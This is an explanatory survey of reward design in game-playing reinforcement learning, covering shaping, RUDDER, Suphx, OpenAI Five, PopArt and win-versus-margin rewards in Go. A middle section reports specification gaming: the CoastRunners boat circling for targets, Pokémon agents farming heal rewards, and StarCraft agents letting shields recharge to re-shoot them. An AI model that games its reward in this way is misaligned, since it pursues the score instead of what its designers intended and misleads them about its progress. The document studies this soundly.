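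The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. With that potential and no randomness, the best move always has a shaped reward of 0 and every mistake has a negative one, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. Nobody has those values in advance, but a rough estimate may be enough. In one of the experiments that Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid and loses 1 point per step. Each attempted move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Ng and colleagues set the potential to the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for the random moves. For a harder grid, where the agent had to collect four flags in order, they used the number of flags left to estimate how many more points the agent would lose.

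According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most studies of whether potential-based bonuses speed up learning have used grid worlds and other low-dimensional systems, while robotics researchers have mostly used ordinary bonuses, which don't guarantee that the goal stays the same. In a large game, someone still has to design a decent potential.

### Paying out the final score in advance

RUDDER, a method Arjona-Medina and colleagues proposed for late rewards, learns from finished games which moments mattered. It also removes the late reward, whereas potential-based shaping keeps it and adds earlier bonuses.

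The agent first plays complete episodes, and the program records each one with its final return. An LSTM, a neural network with memory, then goes through the episodes step by step and learns to predict the final return from everything so far in the episode. When the agent plays again, the reward for each action is the change in that prediction.

Suppose an episode of five moves ends with a score of 10. The network's prediction of that score starts at 0 and is 2, 2, 7, 7 and 9 after the five moves. Each move's reward is the change in the prediction, so the rewards are 2, 0, 5, 0 and 2. These add up to 9, and a final reward of 1 corrects the network's remaining error. The agent gets half the score as soon as it makes the third move, and nothing for the second and fourth.

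The best policy stays the same because the early rewards and the final one always add up to the score the agent got. This is true even if the predictions are terrible, since the final reward makes up the difference. Bad predictions only leave more of the reward at the end, or assign it to the wrong moves for a while. The guarantee assumes that the agent doesn't discount future rewards. With a γ below 1, giving a reward earlier would make it count for more, and some policies would gain more from that than others.

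If the predictions are good enough, each action's contribution is rewarded immediately, so the agent has hardly any future reward to estimate. It can judge an action by averaging the immediate rewards it brings. This avoids the slow backward spread of reward information in temporal-difference learning and much of the noise in Monte Carlo estimates.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared RUDDER with reward shaping on an artificial task. The agent makes 20 moves on a grid, but only the first two matter. Going up and then right loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end. Anything else earns 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER took between 1,000 and 1,200 episodes on average to learn to accept the early loss. Potential-based shaping took between 170,000 and 190,000, depending on the potential, even though the researchers had derived all three potentials from RUDDER's redistribution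 of the reward. A variant of shaping whose potential also depends on the agent's actions took 36,000 in the best case. The gap is large, but the researchers designed the task to expose the weakness of shaping, and few real games set an immediate gain against a larger later one so neatly.

Atari games are a fairer test. The researchers trained agents on 52 of them with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, with and without RUDDER, for 200 million frames per game. They ran each version three times. The table gives average scores over the last ten games of training.

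| Game | PPO alone | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Skiing | −29,977 | −29,978 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |
| Gopher | 102,916 | 23,367 |

Arjona-Medina and colleagues chose the first four games because high scores in them depend on late rewards. In Bowling, the points come only when a turn is over, more than 200 frames after it starts. RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steer the ball towards the pins. In Venture, where the player scores by picking up treasure, it rewarded the agent for entering a room with treasure and then for getting closer to the treasure. In Seaquest, it rewarded going up for oxygen.

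Across all 52 games, RUDDER's results were much less impressive. It finished ahead in 29 and behind in 23. Where points already come promptly, the extra network takes time to train and can assign rewards to actions that didn't earn them, as the researchers saw in Hero. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent never scored, so there was no reward to move earlier. In Skiing, penalties arrive late and every run has some, which should suit the method well, but the score didn't change.

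### A value function as a running score

AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi without human games to imitate or piece values set by programmers. Using only the results of its games against itself, it learned a value function that guided it move by move.

A value network like AlphaGo's learns from the winners of self-play games. After enough games, it can estimate who will win from a given position, long before the game ends.

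Suppose a position has a value of 0.3 for the player to move, which without draws means a 65% chance of winning. If their move lowers the value to −0.2, their chance falls to 40%, and the move was probably a mistake. The player can learn this before the game ends. AlphaZero's search compares moves in the same way.

When a game gives no reward before it ends, the change in value over one move is γV(s′) − V(s), which is the formula for potential-based shaping with the learned value V as the potential. Self-play programs that learn V in effect build their own potential, and it gets closer to the ideal one as they improve.

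However, a learned value offers less protection against errors than true shaping. Bonuses based on a wrong potential cancel out by the end of the episode, but when a search stops early and treats a wrong value as the outcome, only later results can correct the error.

### Which round of mahjong won the game?

In riichi mahjong, the Japanese form of the game, four players compete over several rounds, usually 8 to 12 on Tenhou, a large Japanese website. Each player gets a score after every round, and the final ranking by total score determines each player's reward for the game.

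*Suphx* (Li, Koyamada and colleagues, 2020) describes a mahjong program that could learn from the final ranking or from the score of each round, both of which were poor feedback. The final ranking is what matters, but it is the same for every round of the game, so it doesn't distinguish the rounds the program played well from those it played badly. The round score comes sooner, but it can be a misleading measure of who played well. A player with a big lead in the last round will often play safe and let a player in third or fourth place win it, which loses some points in the round but secures first place in the game.

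The researchers trained a network to predict the final reward from the rounds so far, using records of games between top human players. Its inputs included the score of each round, the running total and who was dealer. Suphx's reward for each round was the prediction after that round minus the prediction after the previous one. A cautious last round that protected the lead therefore earned a positive reward, even if the round score was negative.

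This applies RUDDER's calculation to rounds instead of single moves. However, the predictor learned from human games, and Li and colleagues describe no final reward to correct its errors. The rewards therefore add up to the true result only to the extent that the last prediction is right. It mostly should be, because the scores are known by then.

To measure the benefit, Li and colleagues trained one version of the program on round scores and another on the predicted rewards, for 1.5 million games each. Both versions started from the same program, which had been trained to imitate human players, and reinforcement learning changed only how they chose discards. Each then played a million games against three copies of a weaker program. The version trained on predicted rewards reached a higher *stable rank*, Tenhou's measure of long-term strength, but they show the size of the gain only in a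 plot. They also describe a last round in which both versions had a big lead and a good hand. The version trained on round scores discarded a risky tile to try to win the round, while the other discarded a safe tile and kept first place.

The finished Suphx program reached a stable rank of 8.74 on Tenhou, compared with 7.46 for top human players and about 6.6 for the two best earlier programs. The reward predictor doesn't account for all of this lead. Suphx could also see the other players' hidden tiles at the start of training, and gradually taking this view away brought a further gain in the same tests. The predictor also didn't adjust for luck. A player who wins a round after being dealt a superb hand gets as much reward as one who wins with a terrible hand, and Li and colleagues list this as something to improve.

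### Hand-made rewards in Dota 2

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, got most of its early feedback from human judgement. In Dota 2, two teams of five players compete, with each player controlling one hero. The teams collect gold and experience and fight each other, but a team wins only by destroying a particular building in the opposing base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or about 20,000 steps for the program.

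*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists the rewards, which members of the team drew up at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and made only minor changes to afterwards. Some of these rewards are listed below.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The team wins | 5 to each hero |
| The hero dies | −1 |
| The hero gains gold | 0.006 per unit |
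| The hero gains experience | 0.002 per point |
| The hero's health changes | Up to 2, gained or lost |
| The hero kills an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| The team destroys a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 to each hero |
| The team destroys a barracks | 6 to each hero |

A kill still earns a net reward despite its −0.6 penalty, because it also brings a lot of gold and experience. Destroying a barracks starts out worth 6, more than winning, but OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for the result by a factor that shrinks by 40% every ten minutes. Heroes grow so powerful that late-game rewards would otherwise far outweigh early ones. After half an hour, a barracks is worth 6 × 0.6³, or about 1.3.

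Berner and colleagues based these rewards loosely on potential-based shaping but acknowledge that its guarantees don't apply. For example, a hero earns a reward for gaining gold and keeps that reward after spending or losing the gold, so the rewards don't cancel out. The reward for health is closer to a potential, since a hero who loses health and recovers it ends up with roughly the same total reward as before.

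OpenAI then changed the raw rewards in two ways. First, it subtracted the five opponents' average reward from each hero's reward. If every hero on both sides earns 10, everyone gets 0, so a team can gain only by doing better than the other. This prevents two copies of the program from both doing well by avoiding each other and collecting gold. OpenAI (2018) gives this reason in its first post about the system.

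The other change concerned the division of rewards within a team. If a hero earns ρ and the average on its team is ρ̄, it receives

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

where τ (tau) is a number between 0 and 1 that OpenAI called *team spirit*. Say one hero earns 10 and the other four earn nothing. At τ = 0 it keeps all 10. At τ = 0.3 it keeps 7.6 and the others get 0.6 each, and at τ = 1 everybody gets 2. Full sharing matches the real goal, because the team wins or loses together, but it also means that each hero's reward depends mostly on what four others did. OpenAI therefore began with a low value and raised it during training. In short test runs, a team spirit of 0 worked best for beginners, and 0.5 overtook it as the agents got better. Berner and colleagues expected 1 to be best in the end, but did not run that comparison.

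OpenAI reports that it also raised the discount factor, γ, from 0.998 to 0.9997 in its 2018 training run, which lengthened the half-life of a reward from 46 seconds to five minutes. With a half-life of 46 seconds, a victory 45 minutes away is halved almost 59 times and counts for almost nothing. With a half-life of five minutes, it is halved nine times and keeps about 0.2% of its value. So at the start of a game, the agents were working almost entirely for gold, towers and survival, and the result could influence them only through what those things were worth later. Berner and colleagues later continued training an already trained agent with different discount factors. Longer horizons gave higher win rates, up to the longest they tried, although the gains got smaller.

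### Dota 2 with nothing but the result

Before OpenAI Five, OpenAI built a program that played a simpler version of Dota 2, with one hero on each side. Irpan (2017), in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, correctly guessed that it had learned from shaped rewards, and wrote that using only wins and losses "would be insane". OpenAI also tried using only wins and losses.

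OpenAI trained a one-on-one agent whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost. According to OpenAI, the agent learned about ten times more slowly than usual and nearly stopped improving for a while midway through training. It reached the level of semi-professional players, with a rating of 70 on TrueSkill, which, like Elo, estimates strength from match results. The best one-on-one agent with shaped rewards reached 90.

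So an agent can become good at this game from results alone, which many people had doubted. The other findings are harder to interpret, because OpenAI describes only one run and compares its rating with that of its best agent, which may have had more training and tuning. Nobody knows whether more training time would have closed the 20-point gap, or whether an agent trained without human ideas about gold and kills might eventually have pulled ahead. The factor of ten is also specific to this set of rewards, which was designed by people who knew the game well. The one-on-one game also doesn't involve working out which of five teammates deserves credit.

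Berner and colleagues later covered that gap by training a full team of five on wins and losses only, at small scale, with γ so close to 1 that a victory 45 minutes away kept nearly half its value. The team reached a rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-written program and 254 for the version that beat the world champions. These ratings come from a separate pool of five-hero agents, so they can't be compared with the 70 and 90. The team learned much more slowly than a comparable run with shaped rewards. The researchers noticed that it played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights late in the game. One would expect an agent to improve there first if its only feedback comes at the end.

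OpenAI Five had something like AlphaZero's running score. Alongside the main system, the researchers trained a small network to predict the winner. The agents trained on segments of about 30 seconds, and only the last segment of a game contains the result. For every other segment, the network learned to match its own prediction at the end of the segment, so its earlier predictions gradually came to reflect the result too. In the first match against the champions, the predicted chance that OpenAI Five would win dipped after about 5 minutes, when several of its heroes died, and reached 95% after about 18 minutes, some 20 minutes before the match ended. OpenAI used these predictions to choose heroes and analyse games but, unlike Suphx's designers, didn't reward the agents for changes in them.

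The hand-made rewards worked, but they did not exactly match the goal of winning. While investigating a technical fault, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero made it stronger, winning about 55% of its games against the original. Months of training had not produced this improvement. Berner and colleagues believe this is because both versions earned about the same shaped reward, so the learning algorithm had no signal that one won more often.

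## When do frequent points teach the wrong thing?

OpenAI's engineers invented most of the rewards for their Dota 2 agents, so it is not surprising if those rewards don't always match winning. But the points that a game itself awards can also favour something other than winning. A reinforcement-learning agent maximises its training reward, so if it can earn the most by taking risks that usually lose the game, or by never finishing it, it will learn to play that way.

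### High scores and few wins

In *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*, Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020) found that some agents scored well but lost most of their games. To test whether agents could cope with unfamiliar levels, they chose four games from GVGAI, the collection that includes Frogs, and trained agents on one or two of each game's five levels. After 50 million frames of training, the agents played all five. The researchers recorded both win rates and scores. The GVGAI competition ranks agents by win rate first and score second.

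The study compared the plain A2C learning algorithm with two variants. GAP averages what the network detects over the whole screen, so the agent gets information about what is there but not where. PopArt keeps the numbers the network learns from on a similar scale, whether the game's rewards are large or small. Each version was trained three times from different random starting points, and each trained agent then played every level 20 times.

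In the GVGAI version of Seaquest, the player steers a submarine among dangerous fish. Shooting a fish earns 1 point. Taking four divers to the surface together earns 1,000 points, but taking fewer earns nothing. The player loses by touching a fish or running out of oxygen. *Rolling Horizon Evolutionary Algorithms for General Video Game Playing* (Gaina, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) lists surviving until time runs out as the win condition. Neither winning nor losing changes the score.

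The table gives average scores and win rates over all five levels.

| Training levels | A2C | GAP | PopArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 294 points, 53% won | 88 points, 56% won | 729 points, 15% won |
| First only | 958 points, 55% won | 301 points, 34% won | 306 points, 6% won |
| First and fourth | 2,630 points, 100% won | 2,695 points, 100% won | 3,968 points, 74% won |

PopArt had the lowest win rate in all three rows and the highest score in two of them. After training on the first two levels, it scored more than twice as much as plain A2C but won less than a third as often.

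The point values explain why an agent might play like this. On the first level, plain A2C won 88% of its games with an average of 68 points, so it must have earned most of its points one fish at a time. If a dive for four divers succeeds one time in five and otherwise kills the player, it is still worth 200 points on average, about three times as much as a whole game of careful fishing. An agent that dies loses only the points it would have earned afterwards. An agent that maximises points should therefore dive, even though it would lose four games out of five.

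As a further reason, Balla and colleagues suggest that PopArt's rescaling may make an agent give more weight to positive rewards than to the end of the game. This seems less convincing, because at any moment PopArt divides all returns by the same number, and that doesn't change which policy has the highest return. PopArt may have been better at learning from the rare 1,000-point prizes, which made training unstable for the other two versions. But neither explanation fits the middle row, where PopArt scored only a third as much as plain A2C and still won far less often. Scores varied enormously from game to game, and three training runs are not many. The perfect win rates in the last row also overstate performance a little, because they exclude one failed run each for A2C and GAP.

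The gap was smaller in Aliens, a version of Space Invaders. Killing an alien earns 2 points and dying from an alien's shot loses 1, so an agent that dies to kill one more alien still gains a point. On the two levels used for training, PopArt averaged about 61 points and won just under 80% of its games, while plain A2C averaged about 54 points and won 97%. Across all five levels, PopArt no longer led in points but still had the lowest win rate.

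### When a ghost is worth no more than a pellet

The original DQN agents clipped rewards to a maximum of 1, but Balla and colleagues chose not to. With clipping, four rescued divers would have been worth the same as one fish. Clipping might have raised the win rate, since an agent with no reason to fetch divers has less reason to risk its oxygen, but they did not try it.

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* that if a game has no negative rewards, an agent trained on clipped rewards learns to maximise how often it gets a reward, instead of the sum of its rewards. For example, shooting ten fish gives a clipped return of 10, while rescuing four divers gives 1.

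PopArt, which *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* introduced, avoids this by rescaling the numbers without capping them. The program keeps running estimates of the mean of the returns, μ (mu), and of their standard deviation, σ (sigma), which measures how widely they spread. The network outputs a normalised value n, and the program converts it into points:

value = σn + μ

Whenever μ and σ change, the program also adjusts the last layer of the network so that its predictions in points stay the same. If μ is 5, σ is 10 and the network outputs 2, the predicted value is 25 points. If a big prize then raises μ to 15 and σ to 40, the adjusted network outputs 0.25 for the same position, and the prediction is still 25 points.

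The paper tested this on 57 Atari games with Double DQN, an improved version of DQN. One set of agents learned from clipped rewards, and the other learned from unclipped rewards using PopArt. The table shows some of the scores after 200 million frames.

| Game | Clipped rewards | Real rewards with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 14,841 | 56,218 |
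| Time Pilot | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 60,142 | 589 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth as much as 1,600 points, but the clipped agent had no more reason to eat ghosts than to eat the small pellets that fill the maze. The PopArt agent learned to hunt them. In Time Pilot, the PopArt agent went straight for the mothership, which is worth a lot of points and takes the player to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything else that moved, which was safer and earned more points in the long run. Both agents used a discount factor of 0.99, so neither gave much weight to anything more than a dozen or so seconds away. With such a short horizon, the PopArt agent did worse in Time Pilot even though its rewards matched the game's real scoring.

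PopArt did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 Atari games, and the median difference was close to zero, so restoring the true size of the rewards had little effect in a typical game.

Removing clipping without replacing it works much worse than keeping it. Hessel and colleagues trained a single network to play all 57 games. Its median score was 59.7% of the human benchmark with clipped rewards but 0.3% with the real rewards, because games with huge scores dominated training. With PopArt, it scored 110.7% with clipped rewards and 107.0% with real ones. Several later agents, including Agent57, instead compress the estimated returns with a curve. This became the usual method for unclipped Atari rewards, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Larger rewards still count for more under such a curve, but less than in proportion to their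 size.

### The boat that didn't finish the race

The best-known case of misleading points is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for moving round the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect how well an agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark.

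The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020) uses the same case to illustrate the danger of shaping rewards, as though someone had added the points for targets to help the agent learn. According to OpenAI, the points were already part of the game. This makes the case more troubling, because a researcher who checked only the rewards they had added would have found nothing wrong.

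The fault also depends on the map. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of stories about unexpected behaviour in AI systems, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) doubt that the agent would have gone in circles if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or the course had no lagoon. If the targets had stayed down once hit, the agent could have scored more points only by moving on to new ones.

Human players could have circled the lagoon too, but they know what a race is. OpenAI suggests ways to give the agent some of that knowledge. The agent could imitate people playing the game, or people could rate some of its attempts. It could also train on many similar games and learn that finishing matters, although OpenAI warns that it could learn a wrong idea in the same way.

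### Living off the heal reward

Agents still find such loopholes. *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) describes agents trained on the opening hours of a 1996 Game Boy game in which the player trains creatures called Pokémon, explores a large map and fights a series of gym leaders. Major goals are thousands of steps apart, so the researchers added smaller rewards. An agent earned 2 points for each event, such as beating another trainer, 0.005 for each new place on the map, and a further reward for raising its Pokémon's levels. It also earned 2.5 times the fraction of health that a Pokémon regained, so healing one Pokémon from almost nothing to full health earned more than beating a trainer.

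Agents that started with the Pokémon Bulbasaur came to depend on a reward for healing. Bulbasaur has a move that drains health from its opponent, and the Zubats in one of the game's caves have a similar move. The two can fight almost endlessly, and the agent gets a reward every time Bulbasaur recovers. These agents healed about 400 times per game, compared with about 13 times for agents that started with Squirtle. The Bulbasaur agents beat the first gym leader in 95% of games but never reached the next city. When the researchers removed the heal reward, 26% reached it. In some other runs, agents fought wild Pokémon close to home and went back to the player's mother to heal.

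As with the bicycle that circled its starting point, the reward had no matching penalty, so an agent could lose health and then collect a reward for regaining it. With a potential-based bonus, a penalty for losing health would have cancelled out the reward for regaining it.

The size of a reward can matter as much as its form. When researchers multiplied the reward for visiting new places by ten, agents did almost nothing but explore. They avoided battles to save time and beat the first gym leader in 4% of games instead of 99%. Without that reward, agents visited about 35 places and reached none of the researchers' milestones.

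Agents that could choose their first Pokémon consistently took Charmander, though Squirtle is much better against the first gym leader. The reward for having a Pokémon also biased this choice, because it arrives slightly sooner with Charmander, which takes one step fewer to reach than Squirtle and two fewer than Bulbasaur. The gym leader is more than 3,000 steps away, and at the discount factor of 0.997 that Pleines and colleagues used, a reward at that distance keeps only about 0.01% of its value.

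Dharna and colleagues describe several older cases of the same pattern. In NetHack, a dungeon game, the player must bring an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon to the surface. Agents almost never manage this, so researchers usually train them on the game's score, which rises when they kill monsters, collect gold or go deeper. Many of the high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters there, so their scores overstated their progress.

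In a StarCraft II benchmark from 2019, agents earned rewards for damaging enemy units or their shields. One of the game's species, the Protoss, has shields that recharge. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents spared Protoss units they could have destroyed, let their shields recharge and then shot at the units again.

Rewards for novelty have loopholes too. Peter Whidden's early Pokémon agent earned a reward whenever the screen looked different enough from every screen it had seen before. It soon learned to leave the first room, but once outdoors it kept collecting rewards from flowers, presumably because their animation kept counting as new.

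Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) report in *PokeRL* that agents trained on Pokémon Red with heavy reward shaping often repeat the same actions, open menus over and over, or wander about. To prevent this, their system combines frequent rewards with explicit checks against loops and repeated button presses. Its tasks are leaving the player's house, finding tall grass and winning the first battle, which suggests how hard it is to train agents reliably on this game.

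Careful design can close one loophole at a time, but a theorem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* limits what it can guarantee. The paper defines a pair of reward functions as *hackable* if an agent can do better on one while doing worse on the other. If an agent may follow any policy, including random mixtures, every pair is hackable unless one of the rewards is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. When the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from, some other pairs are also unhackable. Whether points mislead an agent therefore depends partly on which policies it can find, and an agent too weak to discover the lagoon would have kept racing.

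### Traps for short-sighted players

In all these games, the agent collected more points than its designers expected but neglected what they wanted. Points can also mislead an agent when a high total is exactly what its designers want, if small early rewards draw it away from larger later ones. In *Deceptive Games*, Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) built a set of small games to mislead agents in this way. They had 36 planning programs play each level ten times. Like the programs in Frogs, these used a simulator.

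They describe three traps:

- **Greed trap:** a small reward now puts a larger one out of reach. In SisterSaviour, the player can kill three hostages for 2 points each or rescue them for 1 point each. Only a player who has rescued all three can defeat the enemy, which is worth 14. The programs took the better course in 14 of 360 games.
- **Smoothness trap:** the best solution lies among many terrible ones. In DeceptiZelda, a short, safe path leads to an exit worth 1 point, and a corridor full of deadly spiders leads to one worth 10. A program that samples a few ways through the corridor mostly sees itself die. The programs reached the better exit in 4 of 360 games.
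- **Generality trap:** a rule that has always worked suddenly fails. In WaferThinMints, each of the first nine mints earns a point and the tenth kills the player. The programs got this right in 235 of 360 games, since a simulator shows the fatal mint one move ahead.

Different games misled different programs. Three programs that did reasonably well elsewhere almost always failed WaferThinMints, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that these programs had formed a general rule that mints are good. In Butterflies, the best strategy is to let the butterflies multiply before catching them. IceLab, which ranked first overall, found this strategy in only two of its ten games, while a crude greedy search ranked 33rd found it in nine. Programs based on genetic algorithms did better than most in DeceptiZelda, and some tree searches did better in SisterSaviour, but there were few successes in either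 game.

In a follow-up, *"Superstition" in the Network* (2019), Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues trained A2C on four of these games, with five agents per game and five million frames for each. In one of the games, Invest, you start with no points and walk around a small map, collecting a few coins worth 1 point each. If you walk onto one of the three bankers at the top of the map, the banker takes some of your points, disappears, and gives you points after a delay.

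| Banker | Takes | Pays | Delay in time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 |

If your score drops below zero, you lose. Otherwise you win when the time runs out, so the best plan is to collect the coins and then invest with all three bankers as often as you can.

All five agents learned to collect the coins and invest only with the green banker. They then ran to a corner on the far right of the map and stood there until the payment came, instead of waiting nearby to invest again. The run took about as long as the payment delay, so the agents had regularly been paid around the time they reached the corner. Bontrager and colleagues compare this to B. F. Skinner's 1948 experiment, in which pigeons got food from an automatic feeder whatever they did and developed elaborate dances, as if the dancing had produced the food.

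Early in training, when the agents still moved at random, they sometimes invested with all three bankers by accident and scored fairly well. They then learned that bankers take points away, and stopped using blue, then red, then green, before returning to green. Discounting explains part of this. If γ was 0.99, the common Atari setting, blue's 10 points were worth only about 4 when the agents invested, less than the 5 points blue took, so they were right to avoid blue by the measure they trained on. But red still had a discounted profit of about 1.2 points and green about 0.7, and the agents could have used both.

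Even so, A2C averaged 70 points in Invest, more than five of the six planning programs in the comparison. The sixth averaged 190. A2C did worse in Flower, where a seed is worth nothing when it appears and up to 10 points once it has grown. The agents' scores rose during training and then fell, because the agents became so quick at going round the flowers that none had time to grow. In WaferThinMints, A2C came last of the seven, averaging −6, though it had not finished learning when training stopped.

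### The case for frequent points

These examples are not typical, so they don't show that agents should learn only from wins. People designed the deceptive games to mislead agents, and researchers write up the boat that went in circles, not the many agents that scored well by playing well. In the Zelda game that Balla and colleagues used, the player earns points for finding a key and taking it to the door, which is also how to win. When the agents trained on two suitable levels, the three versions ranked in the same order by average score and by win rate, with PopArt first.

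Even in Seaquest, more opportunity to earn points went together with more wins. The fourth level produces divers much more often than the others. Agents trained on it had far higher average scores for all three versions, and won far more of their games, than agents trained on the first two levels. It also isn't obvious that PopArt played Seaquest badly, because anyone trying for a high score would prefer its 729 points to plain A2C's 294.

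Without frequent points, an agent may learn nothing. Rewarding only the final goal in NetHack gives an agent no usable signal, and the Pokémon agents hardly left their home town when they got no reward for exploring. In such games, a designer has to choose between an imperfect reward and one that the agent never receives.

A reward for winning can also teach the wrong thing. An agent rewarded only for winning Seaquest could succeed by dodging fish, coming up for air and ignoring the divers until time ran out. In Missile Command, the player has to protect cities, and the last of the five levels has more cities than missiles, so everyone wins it. Agents trained on one other level won it every time with a score of −7, losing one point for each lost city. Here the score is a much better measure of how well an agent played than the win is.

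Anderson and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave WaferThinMints an exit that wins the game immediately. Without the exit, 26 of the 36 programs reached the maximum score at least once, but only 8 did with it, because most of the others left as soon as they could. The GVGAI competition ranks programs by wins before points, so leaving early hurts a program only in the tie-break, but it is a failure by Anderson and colleagues' standard.

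Planning programs often combine the final result with the score. Gaina and colleagues give a position a value of 1 if the player has won, 0 if the player has lost, and the score rescaled to between 0 and 1 if the game is still going. A program with this rule would never give up a certain win for more divers, but it would walk straight out of the exit in WaferThinMints.

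## Should an agent be rewarded for winning, or for how much it wins by?

In the Seaquest experiments, agents could score many points and still lose. That can't happen in Go, where the player with more points wins. Even so, a program that learns to win Go games often chooses different moves from one that learns to win by as many points as possible.

Suppose a player near the end of a game can choose between two moves. Move A wins 90% of the time by 1 point and otherwise loses by 1. Move B wins 70% of the time by 20 points and otherwise loses by 10.

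If a win earns 1 and a loss −1, A is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average and B is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so an agent should choose A. If the reward is the margin, A is still worth 0.8, but B is worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11 points. The agent should then choose B, even though it loses three times as often.

With a win-loss reward, a player who is ahead should give up extra points for even a little more safety, and a player who is behind should gamble. Suppose White trails by 5 points and can win only through an invasion that works one time in five. White wins by 1 point if it works and loses by 35 if it fails. With a win-loss reward, White should invade, since a 20% chance of winning is better than none. With a margin reward, the invasion is worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 35 = −27.8 points on average, so White should play on quietly and lose by 5.

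A perfect player would never face this conflict. Go involves no luck, so if a player can force a win, the line of play with the largest guaranteed margin also wins. The two rewards conflict only because real players can't calculate to the end of the game and must estimate.

### Why AlphaGo gave points away

AlphaGo learned from wins and losses, not margins (Silver, 2016). In the first game of its match against Ke Jie, the world's top player, it won by half a point, the smallest possible margin (Tom's Hardware, *'AlphaGo' AI Scores Narrow Win Against Ke Jie, World's Top 'Go' Player*). Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, explained that large margins matter less for the program.

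Such a program gives up some points to make its win safer, as in move A, but it gives up others for no benefit. Once the game is decided, a move that keeps a 10-point lead and a move that loses three of those points both win almost every time, so their estimated values are almost identical and the program may play either. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019) cites two endgame moves from a single AlphaGo game as examples. Such moves rarely change who wins, but *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran and colleagues, 2020) says that a series of them can occasionally lose the lead.

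The choice matters more in handicap games. Black moves first in Go, so White normally gets about 7.5 points in compensation, called *komi*. When one player is much stronger, the players can change the komi or give the weaker one extra stones at the start. The stronger player then begins far behind, and a program trained on wins estimates that nearly every move loses, so it has little basis for telling a solid move from a hopeless one. In *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018) add that programs trained only with a komi of 7.5 can't be used with 6.5, which is also common in professional games.

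A program that treats all winning moves alike is also less useful for teaching. A student who reviews a game wants to know the best move in each position, even when several moves win, and the program can't rank those moves.

### A Go program trained on the margin alone

The obvious remedy is to replace the win-loss reward with the margin. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Leela Zero Score* because they found no published evidence for or against the common belief among Go programmers that it doesn't work. They started from Leela Zero, an open-source reconstruction of the version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, and changed its training target from the winner to the final score difference divided by 81, the number of intersections on a 9×9 board. The search then chose moves by their average expected score. The program could no longer resign, because even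 a losing player can save points by playing on.

In each training cycle, the program played 2,000 games against itself, and the researchers trained a new network on recent games. Although the networks learned from margins, the researchers selected them by wins. Each new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it if it won at least 55% of them. The researchers had decided in advance to stop after 40 cycles without a replacement, and they reached that point after 1.4 million games. Enlarging the network at about 900,000 games had brought no real improvement.

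Pasqualini and colleagues compared Leela Zero Score with SAI, a program related to Leela Zero that learns from wins and losses. After a similar number of games, SAI was about 1,500 Elo points stronger. By the Elo formula, Leela Zero Score would win about one game in 5,600 against it, though this is an extrapolation. The best Leela Zero Score network also played 200 games against weaker versions of SAI. It won 92.5% against a version rated about 2500, 48% against one rated about 3000 and 15.5% against one rated about 3500.

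The program also lost 14–1 to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors. It searched 400 positions per move in ten of the games and 20,000 in the other five. It had a clear advantage in several games but won only once, when it was searching 20,000 positions per move.

Rewarding the margin hurt Leela Zero Score in one way in Metta's games. In balanced positions, it repeatedly attacked to increase its margin when it could have settled for a narrow win, and it lost as a result. Morandin and colleagues had predicted this in 2018. The search averages the results of many continuations, so a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a likely win by half a point. A plan that wins by half a point 95% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point has an average margin of 0.45 points. A plan that wins by 40 points 20% of the time and otherwise loses by 9 has an average margin of 0.8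 points, so the search chooses it.

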